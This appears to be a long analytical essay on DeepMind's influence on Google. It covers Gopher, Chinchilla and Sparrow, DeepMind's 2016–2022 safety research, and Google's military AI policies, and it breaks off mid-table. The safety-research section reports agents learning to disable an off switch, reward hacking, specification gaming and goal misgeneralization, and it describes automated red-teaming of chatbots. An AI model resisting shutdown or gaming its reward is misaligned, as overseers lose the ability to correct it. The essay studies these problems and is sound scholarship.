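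Hassabis has kept up the warnings. In a January 2026 interview with Semafor, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, he said it "may be a good thing" that AI was not advancing faster. Ahmed (2026), in *Forget the chatbot wars*, reports that Hassabis, who was running Google's side of the commercial race at the time, had a "gnawing feeling" that getting AGI safely over the line matters much more than that race.

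### Gopher's year of silence

DeepMind had waited much longer to announce an earlier model, Gopher, which had 280 billion weights, compared with 175 billion for OpenAI's GPT-3. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* dates Gopher to December 2020, seven months after OpenAI published GPT-3, and rates Gopher as the better model. DeepMind did not announce it until 8 December 2021.

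*Language modelling at scale* (Rae, Irving and Weidinger, 2021) presented Gopher alongside a study of 21 risks from language models, and promised that DeepMind would "remain cautious and thoughtful". If preparing that study caused the delay, DeepMind gave up a year of scientific credit for safety when nobody outside was asking it to. That would be good evidence of sincerity, because a sacrifice made in private doesn't impress anyone.

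However, DeepMind does not seem to have explained the delay, and there are other possible reasons for it. In December 2020 Google forced out Timnit Gebru in a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models, so it was a bad month to announce a new model. Kahn (2021), in *DeepMind debuts massive language A.I. that approaches human-level reading comprehension*, saw the study of risks as an attempt to protect DeepMind from that kind of criticism.

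DeepMind may also have thought it had little to lose by waiting. Rethink Priorities concludes that DeepMind and Google had the engineers, data and computers to build a model like GPT-3, but were slow to see how useful one would be. DeepMind's statements in December 2021 support this. Koray Kavukcuoglu told Kahn that selling Gopher was "not the focus right now", and another researcher called language one part of a broader portfolio. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), the paper on Gopher, had a section on getting the model to hold conversations, so DeepMind could have started on a chatbot product then if it had wanted one.

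The year of silence is therefore poor evidence of DeepMind's motive, because any one of fear of harm, fear of criticism or lack of interest would have led to it.

### The decision to publish Chinchilla

DeepMind's decision about Chinchilla is more revealing because publication carried little risk of embarrassment. The research concerned how to spend a fixed training budget. The amount of calculation needed to train a language model is roughly

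**calculation ≈ 6 × weights × tokens**

where tokens are the words and pieces of words in the training text. A developer with a fixed budget can have a larger model or more text, but has to give up some of one to get more of the other.

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) reports on more than 400 models that DeepMind trained to find the best balance between weights and training tokens. DeepMind found that the two should grow at the same rate, so a developer whose training budget quadruples should double both. Most developers had been building bigger models while keeping the amount of text about the same. DeepMind tested the finding with Chinchilla, which had the same training budget as Gopher but a quarter of the weights and about four times as much training text. Chinchilla did better than Gopher, GPT-3 and a model with 530 billion weights on a wide range of tests.

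The rule of thumb is 20 training tokens per weight, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). By this rule, Chinchilla's 70 billion weights needed 1.4 trillion tokens, and Gopher's would have needed 5.6 trillion. Developers now often train small models on far more text than this, because the rule minimises error for a given training budget but doesn't account for the later cost of running the model.

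Any competitor could use the finding to train a better model for the same money. The model would also be smaller and so cheaper to run, which matters a great deal for a chatbot with millions of users. Nobody was likely to attack DeepMind for publishing a formula about training budgets, and outsiders wouldn't have noticed if it hadn't. So a laboratory that cared only about its reputation would have published the finding and taken the credit, while one that cared mainly about slowing a dangerous race would have had a strong reason to withhold it.

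DeepMind published the results in March 2022. Hassabis told Time that its internal ethics board had discussed whether publishing them would be unethical, since less scrupulous companies might use them to release more powerful systems without proper safeguards. He said one reason DeepMind went ahead was that "we weren't the only people to know."

This is a weak reason. If a few other leading laboratories had made the same discovery, publication mainly informed everyone else, which could well have included the less scrupulous companies that worried the board. A better defence is that the finding would have leaked or appeared in someone else's paper within months. *Publication decisions for large language models* found that researchers at leading laboratories still had a strong incentive to publish details of how they trained their models. DeepMind would also have had trouble keeping scientists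 who could not publish their best work.

The discussion itself is evidence on the other side, because a company worried only about its image had no need to debate a danger the public couldn't see. Some invented numbers show how this evidence compares with the decision to publish. Suppose an investigator starts with a 50% chance that DeepMind's commitment to safety was strong enough to govern its decisions. If a laboratory with that commitment would publish the results 40% of the time, and any other laboratory 90% of the time, learning that DeepMind published them lowers the chance to 31%. If the first kind of laboratory would hold a serious ethical debate beforehand 80% of the time, and the second kind 30% of the time, learning of the debate raises the chance to 54%.

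So if the debate was serious, it roughly cancels out the decision. The public evidence for the debate is Hassabis's own account, from an interview about the need for caution. Minutes from early 2022 would be far more convincing.

Google DeepMind later became more willing to withhold research. A 2025 press report excerpted on Slashdot describes a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. The report is about the laboratory's growing role in Google's effort to make money from the technology. Hassabis had earlier told Time that the industry might soon have to publish less openly because of "freeloaders," including hostile states. He may have been thinking of safety as well as business. Still, DeepMind did not impose such a delay on Chinchilla, and the practice became normal once Google was competing to sell chatbots.

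### Other reasons to keep Sparrow private

DeepMind had no consumer product to put a chatbot into, while Google had its search engine and Google Assistant. The lack of a product can't be the whole explanation, because DeepMind had made AlphaFold's predictions freely available to scientists, and a public demonstration needs only a website. But demonstrating Sparrow would have been expensive, since it wrote eight answers for every one the user saw.

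DeepMind's research interests explain more. According to a description of Mallaby's book on the website Stafforini, DeepMind never considered language models the only route to AGI, and ChatGPT took it by surprise. The *Book review* on Millicosm goes further, saying that Hassabis the scientist had no interest in language models. Hassabis told Fulterer that the inelegance of language AI had disappointed his "research soul". A laboratory with this attitude might build a chatbot to learn how people can supervise AI, write up the results, and never seriously consider launching it.

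Google might also have refused to allow a release, as it had with LaMDA. Sparrow used Google's search engine, and the public would have blamed Google for Sparrow's mistakes. But there is no sign that DeepMind asked. Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, chaired its internal ethics review committee. When Time asked her what happened if DeepMind's leaders disagreed with Alphabet's, she replied, "We haven't had that issue yet." Her answer would have been misleading if Google had recently blocked Sparrow against DeepMind's wishes. DeepMind's leaders may not have asked because they expected Google to refuse.

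Of the other possible reasons for not releasing Sparrow, concern for reputation is the hardest to distinguish from commitment to safety. ChatGPT's release should have helped to distinguish them, because it made the public more tolerant of a chatbot's mistakes without making the mistakes any less harmful. Within months DeepMind went from saying it was not close to an application to planning a wider release, which fits concern for reputation better than commitment to safety. But DeepMind may also have changed its plans because it had become more interested in chatbots.

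The planned private beta was still much more cautious than what OpenAI had done, and consistent with Hassabis's preference for gradual release. The merger in April 2023 then cut the experiment short. Google had already launched Bard, and Hassabis was about to take charge of Gemini, so there was little point in launching Sparrow as well. Sparrow's continued absence after the merger is therefore not evidence of how cautious DeepMind was.

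### Whether the caution was sincere

Someone who believes Hassabis is sincere can point to a long record that began before he had anything to gain from it at Google. Alan Eustace, who led Google's first visit to DeepMind in 2013, told Time that Hassabis's concern about the dangers of AI was evident from their first conversation. Eustace was on the buyer's side, so his account is better evidence than Hassabis's own recollections. Hassabis also called for caution before ChatGPT, when, as Perrigo notes, people still saw even talk of AGI as fringe. DeepMind's researchers published Sparrow's failures in detail, including the biases that their own training had made worse. And if the debate over Chinchilla took place as Hassabis described it, DeepMind's leaders were worrying about a danger that no journalist or regulator had raised.

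A sceptic can answer that DeepMind's caution never required it to give up anything it badly wanted. It kept Gopher quiet and did not release Sparrow, but it had no plan to sell either model. When safety conflicted with scientific credit over Chinchilla, it chose the credit. When a competitor succeeded with a chatbot, Hassabis began talking about war. An outsider cannot tell whether DeepMind was sincere and changed its mind under pressure, or whether its concern for safety had never affected its decisions.

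The sceptic is more convincing about DeepMind's decisions than about its founders' beliefs. Hassabis and Legg probably meant their warnings, which began too early and continued too long to have been only public relations. But Sparrow is poor evidence that their fears determined what DeepMind did. The simplest explanation for why DeepMind did not release it is that it was a research project with serious flaws and no commercial sponsor. Irving's team probably had good reasons to care about those flaws, but any competent company would have wanted to fix them too.

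### What the motive changed

This is a case of overdetermination. Suppose that concern for safety alone would have kept Sparrow private until ChatGPT appeared with probability 0.60, and that all the other reasons together would have done so with probability 0.95. If they work independently, the chance that at least one of them is enough is

1 − (0.40 × 0.05) = 0.98

Concern for safety therefore adds only three percentage points to the chance that DeepMind would withhold Sparrow, even though in this example it would usually have been enough by itself to prevent a release. The period in question is also short, since ChatGPT appeared less than ten weeks after the Sparrow paper. An assessor could argue that the period was almost two years by counting from Gopher, but DeepMind had even less interest in products then.

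Those three points measure the motive's effect inside DeepMind, not the purchase's effect on Google. Without the purchase, Google would still have had LaMDA but no Sparrow to withhold. DeepMind could not make Google more cautious by building an extra chatbot and then not releasing it.

Sparrow might count for a little more in a judgement of the purchase as a whole. Meta opened two language models to the public in 2022, so if Facebook had bought DeepMind instead, a chatbot like Sparrow might have reached the public before ChatGPT. Chinchilla counts slightly the other way. DeepMind's researchers would probably have published it under most owners, and by Hassabis's account others already knew what it showed, so the paper may have informed the wider field only a few months early.

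### Finding

DeepMind did not release Sparrow, waited a year to announce Gopher, and published the Chinchilla results for any competitor to use. Without DeepMind, Google would have had neither Sparrow nor Gopher, and would probably still have kept LaMDA from the public until ChatGPT appeared. DeepMind therefore made almost no difference to Google's caution, and publishing Chinchilla may have sped up the whole field slightly. Confidence in this small effect is high because it does not depend on DeepMind's motives, which are much less certain. Hassabis and Legg were probably sincere, but there is no known case before the merger in which they gave up a chatbot release they wanted because they thought it was dangerous.

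## How much DeepMind's safety research added, 2016 to 2022

DeepMind's decisions about its own chatbot did little to make Google more careful, but its researchers also published work on controlling AI that any developer could use. Seven publications from 2016 to 2022 stand out, and researchers still use several of their ideas. How much credit the purchase deserves for them depends on how much later the same results would have appeared if Google had never bought DeepMind.

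### Agents that people can switch off

Most of the early work concerned reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent learns by trial and error to earn reward, a number its designers define. Switching an agent off usually reduces the reward it earns, so it may learn to prevent the shutdown. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong looked for learning methods that avoid this problem.

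Their example is a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, an operator shuts the robot down and brings it in, so the average reward for a trip outside is only 0.5. The robot learns to stay indoors, although its designers wanted it to go out.

Whether this happens depends on how the agent learns. After each action, two standard methods move their estimate of that action's value towards different targets:

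**Q-learning: reward + γ × value of the best next action**

**Sarsa: reward + γ × value of the next action the agent actually takes**

Here γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the best next action is worth 1, but half the time an operator forces the agent to take a worthless one. Q-learning still values the next step at 1, while Sarsa comes to value it at 0.5. A Sarsa agent therefore learns to avoid places where people interrupt it, unlike a Q-learning agent. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is already safely interruptible in this sense, provided the agent still explores enough between interruptions, and that a simple change makes Sarsa safe too. Newspapers called this Google's "big red button", which was misleading because the difficulty lies in training a machine that doesn't learn to protect itself from an off switch, rather than in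 installing one.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) turned this and seven other safety problems into tiny computer games. The agent moves around a board of at most ten squares by ten, typically losing a point per step and gaining 50 for reaching the goal. A separate performance score, hidden from the agent, measures what the researchers really want.

In the off-switch game, one tile on the way to the goal freezes the agent half the time, and it then loses points until the game ends at 100 steps. The agent can disable the tile by stepping on a button. According to *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which reuses the game, the detour takes 12 steps instead of 8. An agent that ignores the button can expect about

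(0.50 × 42) − (0.50 × 100) = −29

points, while one that presses it gets 38. The reward therefore strongly favours disabling the off switch. A learning algorithm called A2C did learn to press the button. Rainbow, which is based on Q-learning, ignored the interruptions as the theory predicted, although the researchers had to change their code slightly to get this result.

Both algorithms did badly at most of the other games. In one, the agent can finish with 45 points by taking a short route that pushes a box into a corner, where nobody can get it out, or with 43 by taking a longer route. Both algorithms took the short route, which has a hidden score of 35, compared with 43 for the long one. In another game, the researchers moved a bridge over lava by one square after training. Both algorithms then averaged below −70, sometimes because they ran straight into the lava.

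Leike and colleagues said that failure on the hidden scores was to be expected because neither algorithm had any way to deal with these problems. The games are useful as a minimum standard, since a method that is unsafe on a tiny board is unlikely to be safe in a real warehouse. Researchers now test language models on them. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) gives the models a text version of the board and the available moves, without mentioning goals or dangers. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications* also recasts five of the games as office tasks, such as moving a database. The theoretical question is still open too. *The Veto Variable* (2026) analyses human override as a disadvantage to a machine, whatever the machine's goal.

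### Learning from human choices

Some goals are easy to recognise but hard to define. A person can tell a good backflip from a bad one, but would struggle to write a formula that rewards only good ones. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, replaced the formula with human choices. Three processes run at the same time:

1. The agent acts, and a standard learning algorithm adjusts it to earn more of the reward that a second neural network predicts.
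2. A person watches two clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and chooses the better one.
3. The second network adjusts its predictions to fit the choices people have made so far.

The network turns its predicted rewards into the probability that a person will prefer clip 1 to clip 2:

**P = e^(R₁) / (e^(R₁) + e^(R₂))**

R₁ and R₂ are the total predicted rewards for the two clips. If they are 2 and 1, the formula gives clip 1 a 73% chance of being chosen. If people keep choosing clip 2 in such cases, training lowers R₁ or raises R₂. The researchers also assumed that people choose at random 10% of the time, which brings the 73% down to 71%.

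On eight simulated robotics tasks, an agent trained on 700 human choices nearly matched one trained on the true reward. The results on seven Atari games were more mixed, even with 5,500 choices. The method equalled or beat ordinary training on some games, but with human feedback it could not get past the first level of Q\*bert. It also taught a simulated robot to do backflips, for which no reward formula existed, with 900 choices made in under an hour.

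These results have some weaknesses, since the robotics results with human feedback came from one run per task, and the researchers gave the feedback themselves for two of those tasks and for the backflips. But the method was cheap, because people had to judge less than 1% of what the agent did. For an Atari game, the researchers estimated that about five hours of human work cost $36 at the American minimum wage and the computing cost $25. Earlier researchers had trained agents from human rankings, and the main advance was making this affordable for modern neural networks.

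The experiments also showed why people have to keep giving feedback throughout training. When the researchers collected all the choices at the start, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so it kept the rally going endlessly.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) made this approach the centre of a plan for aligning more capable systems. A developer would train a reward model on a user's feedback and then use it to train an agent. If a task was too hard for the user to judge alone, AI assistants trained in the same way could help.

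Preference learning became a routine part of making chatbots, including ChatGPT and DeepMind's Sparrow. Developers now combine it with automatic checks on tasks such as mathematics and programming. The problem it addresses, badly specified goals, persists. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) lists such goals as one of two general ways in which training for reward could produce an AI that acts against its makers' intentions. The other is a goal that looks right in training but turns out to be wrong in use.

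### Wrong goals and offensive chatbots

DeepMind's researchers wrote about both. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines its subject as behaviour that meets the literal terms of an objective without achieving the intended outcome, as when a student copies homework to get a good mark. The endless Pong rally is another example. A co-author commented on LessWrong's copy that they meant it as an accessible introduction for machine-learning researchers, not as a source of new ideas. The problem persists, and *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* studies it under an older name.

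An agent can also learn the wrong goal when its designers have specified the reward correctly. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that was rewarded for visiting coloured spheres in the right order. During training, it had a partner that always knew the order. When the researchers substituted a partner that always got the order wrong, the agent followed it and collected penalties. The agent could still navigate well and had access to information about the penalties, but it had learned to follow its partner.

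The same thing happened with Gopher. The researchers showed it ten examples of algebra problems, each with two unknown quantities to ask the user about. When they asked it for 6 + 2, it replied, "What's 6?"

More varied training can help. In a simple game with apples, shields and monsters, an agent trained in episodes of 25 steps kept collecting shields after it had destroyed all the monsters, when it should have turned to the apples. An agent trained in episodes of 100 steps did not do this because it had sometimes played without monsters. But a developer has to think of the right variations in advance, which is much harder outside a game.

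Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, worked on a more immediate problem, which was finding out what a chatbot might say before the public does. Developers had been paying people to provoke their chatbots, a practice called red-teaming, but people are expensive and think of only so many questions. The researchers automated it in three steps:

1. One language model writes questions.
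2. The chatbot answers them.
3. A classifier, a model trained to recognise offensive language, flags the bad answers.

Gopher generated both the questions and the answers. Given a simple prompt for a list of questions to ask someone, it produced 500,000. The classifier flagged 18,444 of the answers (3.7%) as offensive.

The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward the question-writing model for getting offensive answers, and the rate of offensive answers rose to over 40%. But the questions were repetitive, and 78% of them contained the word "invisible", as in "If you were invisible, what would you do?" So a developer needs the varied questions to find different kinds of failure, and the harder ones to imitate a user determined to cause trouble.

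In other tests, the chatbot repeated private training data and gave out real phone numbers as its own. It also spoke more offensively about some groups of people than about others. One offensive answer made further ones more likely, which suggests that a chatbot should end such conversations early. The main limitation is that the classifier can flag harmless answers and miss harmful ones. Using language models to test other language models has since become common.

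### The authors and their other options

Many of these authors could have done their work at Facebook if it had bought DeepMind, so Google's purchase deserves credit only for results that another owner would have delayed or lost.

Outsiders also did part of the work. Armstrong was at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and was a research associate of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, according to MIRI's *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016). Three of the preferences paper's six authors worked at DeepMind, while Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei were at OpenAI. Christiano had been writing about the approach since 2015. He considered testing it with artificial feedback first, but Amodei, his manager, persuaded him to start with real people. The two would probably have done the experiment without DeepMind, perhaps a few months later.

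The authors' later careers suggest that this kind of work followed people from one laboratory to another:

- Jan Leike co-wrote four of the seven publications at DeepMind. In early 2021 he took over the OpenAI team that trained language models on human feedback, and he later moved to Anthropic.
- Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI from Google Brain in 2017 and started that same team. He then went to DeepMind, where he co-wrote the red-teaming paper. He later became chief scientist of the British government's AI safety institute.
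- Ethan Perez, the red-teaming paper's lead author, was also at New York University and soon moved to Anthropic.

Leike and Irving clearly could do similar work at OpenAI, so not everything they did at DeepMind would have been lost without the purchase. But they moved when several laboratories wanted people like them. In 2016 OpenAI was a few months old, and very few employers would pay someone to study whether an agent resists being switched off. Some of the early authors might have taken university posts or ordinary machine learning jobs instead. The chance that DeepMind's safety researchers would have done the same work elsewhere was therefore probably much higher by 2022 than in 2016.

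DeepMind did not regularly publish the size of its safety team. The seven publications name fewer than 30 people from DeepMind, including visitors, which is under 3% of the roughly one thousand people the laboratory employed by 2020. This count misses safety researchers who wrote other papers and includes some people who mostly worked on language models, so it is only a rough guide. It does suggest that long-term safety was a small part of what Google was paying for.

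### How soon others would have found the results

Most of the ideas closely resembled work outside DeepMind. The table gives a rough judgement of how much later each result would have appeared if DeepMind's authors had worked on something else.

| Result | Work elsewhere | Plausible delay |
|---|---|---|
| Safely interruptible agents | Two related proposals from 2015, one of them by Armstrong | 6 to 12 months |
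| Learning from human preferences | Christiano and Amodei's project at OpenAI | 0 to 6 months |
| Safety gridworlds | A few safety tasks in OpenAI's collection of test environments | 1 to 2 years |
| Reward modelling as a research plan | Christiano's and Irving's plans at OpenAI | 6 to 12 months |
| Specification gaming | *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which covered the same problem in 2016 | Little, since it was an introduction |
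| Automated red-teaming | Anthropic's red-teaming with human testers | 6 to 12 months |
| Goal misgeneralization | An earlier demonstration by Langosco and colleagues | Little for the idea, longer for some examples |

The gridworlds have the longest delay because building a good set of tests is tedious and brings less prestige than developing a new method. Goal misgeneralization has one of the shortest delays. Shah and colleagues acknowledged the earlier research, broadened its definition beyond reinforcement learning and added examples. *The Veto Variable* credits Langosco and colleagues with demonstrating the problem, and Shah and colleagues with companion demonstrations.

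The estimate for red-teaming is less certain. Anthropic published *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) and a collection of 38,961 attacks seven months after DeepMind's paper. It tested models of three sizes and found that, among those trained on human feedback, the larger ones were harder to provoke into harmful output. This is strong evidence that other laboratories were working on the subject, but Anthropic relied on human testers, so automated red-teaming might have taken longer to develop without DeepMind.

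### Whether Google would have paid for it

Google would have paid for some of this without DeepMind. It already paid people to provoke LaMDA, so it had a use for cheaper red-teaming. It would probably have developed or copied an automated method once it was preparing to release a chatbot.

Google had much less reason to fund research on off switches and simple simulated environments with lava hazards. Google Brain did support *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, but no lasting team grew out of it. At DeepMind, safety research had a founder's protection. Shane Legg co-wrote four of the seven publications, which is unusual for someone in his position and is better evidence of his concern than speeches would be.

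Facebook might also have let Legg keep a safety team, since the work cost little compared with DeepMind's other research, though it would have had no obligation to do so.

### A worked estimate

The considerations above can go into a simple calculation. It uses two invented assumptions:

- If its authors had worked on something else, a typical result would have appeared 12 months later.
- If Google had not bought DeepMind, there is a 60% chance that the same authors would have produced the result elsewhere just as quickly, including at a DeepMind with another owner.

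The purchase then made a difference in the other 40% of cases, so the expected gain is

**0.40 × 12 = 4.8 months**

The result depends heavily on the 60% figure. Using 40%, which might suit a paper from 2016, gives 7.2 months, while 80%, which might suit one from 2022, gives 2.4 months.

The calculation leaves out what the authors would have done instead. If they would have done other safety research worth half as much, the net gain falls from 4.8 months to the equivalent of 2.4. They might also have worked more slowly elsewhere for lack of computers or colleagues. If moving would have delayed their work by three months, the expected gain rises to (0.60 × 3) + (0.40 × 12) = 6.6 months.

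Early results can also go unused. Christiano hoped to apply preference learning to language models in the first half of 2018, but OpenAI completed its first such project in 2019. He has since conceded that much of the follow-up research worked poorly until the models improved, so people could have done it later. A few months gained in 2017 may have been worth very little by 2022. Still, scientific work usually matters because it makes something happen sooner, so months are a reasonable unit for what DeepMind's research added, even if nobody can measure them precisely.

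### Safety research against capability research

DeepMind spent far more effort making AI powerful than making it safe. An assessor who counts the safety papers should also count the Atari system, AlphaGo, Gopher and Chinchilla, all of which helped or encouraged others to build more capable AI.

This could easily reverse the verdict. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the seven publications cover a tenth of the research needed to make AGI safe, and that the purchase brought that tenth forward by 4.8 months. That is roughly equivalent to bringing all of the research forward by half a month. If the purchase also brought dangerous AI forward by one month, the world would have lost about half a month of preparation overall.

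Much of the capability research, like the safety research, would have happened under another owner, so it should be discounted too, though probably by less. AlphaGo and Gopher needed enormous computing power, which Google supplied and a poorer owner could not have. The gridworlds needed very little, and the preferences experiment cost about $25 in computing for each Atari run. So Google's money probably sped up DeepMind's capability research more than its safety research. This argument is weaker if the alternative owner is Facebook, which could also have paid for the computers.

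The two kinds of research overlap, which gives DeepMind a partial defence. Perez and colleagues needed a large language model to study how one fails, and nobody could have learned much about misbehaving chatbots in 2016. But not every safety-minded laboratory has to help build the largest models. Perez and colleagues found that smaller models were also effective at writing the test questions, and by 2022 there were other large chatbots to test. The defence works best for researchers who study systems somebody else would have built anyway.

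Therefore, DeepMind's research as a whole may well have done more to hasten the danger than to reduce it. This judgement is about the purchase's effect on the world, but DeepMind's capability research probably changed Google's own position much less, because Google would still have had Google Brain and the transformer.

### Preference learning and the market for chatbots

Preference learning may have done harm, because it helped make chatbots good enough to sell. Christiano responded to this concern in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a LessWrong post about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). He argued that training a model to imitate good answers works nearly as well, and that others would have adopted RLHF as it became more valuable. A commenter replied that RLHF accounted for most of ChatGPT's success, and that ChatGPT's effect was comparable to $10 billion of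 extra investment in AI.

The evidence is mixed on how much reinforcement learning on human preferences improved OpenAI's models. OpenAI released one model trained largely on highly rated answers, then another trained with reinforcement learning. Christiano thought comparisons showed a real but modest improvement, while another user found ChatGPT much better at conversation than the earlier model. The models may have differed in other ways, so neither impression settles the question.

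The two sides' estimates were closer than their language suggested. Christiano guessed that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks. The commenter estimated eight to sixteen weeks and attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to preference learning. On his figures, preference learning brought powerful AI forward by at least four to eight weeks, which is a serious harm if one thinks the field was already moving too fast.

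If Christiano and Amodei would have done the work at OpenAI anyway, little of that cost is due to DeepMind, but DeepMind also deserves little counterfactual credit for the method's benefits. An admirer can't fairly list preference learning among DeepMind's main contributions to safety and then blame OpenAI alone for its effect on the market.

### Making the subject respectable

DeepMind's most important contribution to safety research may have been to make the field more respectable. A few years after people had dismissed Legg's talk of AGI, a laboratory famous for beating Lee Sedol was publishing papers on how to stop an agent from disabling its off switch. A doctoral student who wanted to work on this problem could show those papers to a sceptical supervisor. If this brought even a few dozen able people into the field, their work could easily have contributed more than the seven publications.

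*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* also helped make the field respectable, as did well-known researchers at OpenAI who took long-term risk seriously. Later, language models made the subject hard to dismiss, because anyone could watch one misbehave. DeepMind therefore probably made AI safety acceptable to other researchers somewhat sooner than it would otherwise have been, perhaps by a year. Asking people who entered the field between 2016 and 2020 what persuaded them would test this better than counting papers.

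A good reputation for safety can also help a laboratory hire people who would otherwise refuse to help build AGI. If some of them went on to work on Gopher or AlphaGo's successors, DeepMind's reputation helped speed up the technology as well as benefiting the safety field.

### Finding

DeepMind's researchers wrote or co-wrote useful safety papers, and Google paid for a lasting safety team. Without DeepMind, Google would probably have developed ways to test its chatbots and supported a few people working on long-term risk, but it would not have kept a comparable team throughout these years. DeepMind therefore added substantially to Google's safety research. Its effect on the wider field was smaller: it brought a typical result forward by something like several months and gave some help in making the subject respectable. Confidence is moderate about the team, because Google Brain's own effort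 was small and its leading people left. Confidence is low about the number of months, and lower still about whether the safety research outweighed the capability research Google was funding at the same time.

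## Google's ban on AI for weapons as a test of DeepMind's influence

DeepMind's safety research seldom interfered with anything Google wanted to sell, so military contracts are a better test of what DeepMind could make Google give up. In 2014 DeepMind's founders obtained a ban on military use of their technology, and in April 2026 Google agreed to supply Gemini, which Google DeepMind builds, for classified work at the Pentagon. For more than half of that period, Google also had its own ban on AI for weapons.

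### Project Maven

In September 2017 Google's cloud division signed a contract under Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone video. Greene (2018), who ran the division at the time, described it in *Incorporating Google’s AI Principles into Google Cloud* as a limited contract for identifying objects in low-resolution footage, with the overall aim of saving lives. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, describes the analysis as part of the Pentagon's targeting work. Both descriptions can be accurate, because software that identifies a lorry in drone footage can help soldiers either avoid it or bomb it.

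Google tried to conceal its role by working through the contractor ECS Federal, according to The Intercept (2018). Executives played the contract down as worth only $9 million, although the company expected the work to grow to $250 million a year. Even that would have been under 0.2% of Alphabet's 2018 revenue, so Google gave up little when it later withdrew.

The news came out in March 2018. By mid-April more than 3,000 employees had protested, Fortune (2018) reported, while Google insisted that the work was "non-offensive". Several people resigned. In early June Google told staff that it would not renew the contract, and Greene promised to complete the existing work but not seek more.

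Google took on Maven more than three and a half years after it accepted DeepMind's ban on military use in 2014. The ban therefore did not make Google's managers wary of military AI in general, which weakens the idea that it worked by quietly deterring them. It may have kept DeepMind's own technology out of Maven, but Google hardly needed DeepMind to recognise objects in pictures, since it had bought Hinton's company in 2013.

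### Who wrote the AI Principles

Pichai published Google's AI Principles on 7 June 2018. They set out seven objectives and ruled out four kinds of application. One was weapons and anything else whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or directly help someone to injure them. Another was surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. Pichai added that Google would keep working with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue.

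The scope of the ban depended heavily on the words "principal purpose". It plainly covered a rifle sight but not a general-purpose language model, however an army later used the model. The ban might also have covered Maven, depending on whether finding objects in drone video "directly" facilitates injury. CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance* pointed out that Pichai did not specify how anyone would hold Google to the Principles.

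There is little evidence that DeepMind wrote the Principles. Greene said that the cloud division had worked closely with "our leading AI researchers", but she named nobody, and the phrase could refer to Jeff Dean's colleagues at Google Brain as easily as to Hassabis. She also said that her division had seen the need for principles when it first considered the Maven contract. That account suits her, because it presents as foresight what most people saw as a retreat. But CBS News also reported that Google had been assembling a patchwork of policies on such questions for years.

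DeepMind's part in applying the Principles is better documented. Bloomberg reported that Mustafa Suleyman served on a small group that Google formed after the uproar over Maven to vet particular projects (carried in Fortune, 2019). He can't have served for much more than a year, since DeepMind placed him on leave in August 2019. If he persuaded the group to reject a contract that Google's other managers would have accepted, DeepMind deserves credit, but no such case is publicly known.

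DeepMind's clause could also have served as a model, because it showed that a part of Google could refuse military work and still prosper. But thousands of employees were already demanding that the whole company stop doing military work, and their protest was probably enough to produce a ban by itself.

The ban had some effect at first. In October 2018 Google withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit the Principles. Google also lacked some of the certifications the contract required, so it had less to lose by withdrawing.

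### The pledge against autonomous weapons

Six weeks after Pichai published the Principles, DeepMind itself signed a pledge against lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. The Future of Life Institute (2018), an American non-profit that works on risks from dangerous technologies, announced the pledge on 18 July. Signatories promised to "neither participate in nor support" the development, manufacture, trade or use of these weapons. More than 160 companies and organisations signed, along with 2,400 individuals.

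DeepMind signed the pledge against killer robots as an organisation, and Defense One (2018) lists Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman among the individual signatories. The World Economic Forum's *These tech leaders have signed a pledge against killer robots* (2018) also names Dean. He joined Google long before it acquired DeepMind, so his signature suggests that Google would have had at least one senior opponent of such weapons without DeepMind.

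Signing the pledge required very little of DeepMind, because Google had just promised to build no weapons at all. The pledge is also narrower than the Principles. An AI system that recommends targets for an officer to approve might break the Principles without breaking the pledge. The pledge became a serious test of its signers only after Google dropped its own ban.

### The letter of May 2024

By 2024, Google's cloud business was selling AI developed at DeepMind to several governments and militaries, according to TIME. Nearly 200 people at Google DeepMind signed a letter asking the company to drop its military contracts, which they thought violated the AI Principles. GZERO Media's *Deep conflict at DeepMind* dates the letter to 16 May and says the signers made up about 5% of the lab's staff. Employees have also objected to Project Nimbus, a roughly $1.2 billion cloud agreement that Google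 and Amazon signed with the Israeli government in 2021.

Google continued the work. It had a respectable argument under its own rules, since the principal purpose of cloud computing is not to serve as a weapon. The signers' complaint was closer than Google's argument to the spirit of the Principles, and much closer to the 2014 promise, which had covered military use of any kind.

The letter is good evidence that DeepMind's technology was reaching armies before Google changed its rules. It is less useful for distinguishing DeepMind's influence from everyone else's, because the laboratory had merged with Google Brain a year earlier and some of the signers may have come from Brain.

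### The removal of the exclusions

On 4 February 2025 Google replaced the Principles. Hassabis and James Manyika announced the change in *Responsible AI*, a Google post that opens with the company's annual report on its safety work. The new version has three general tenets about innovation, responsibility and collaboration, and no longer lists excluded applications.

| Excluded in 2018 | Treatment in the 2025 post |
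|---|---|
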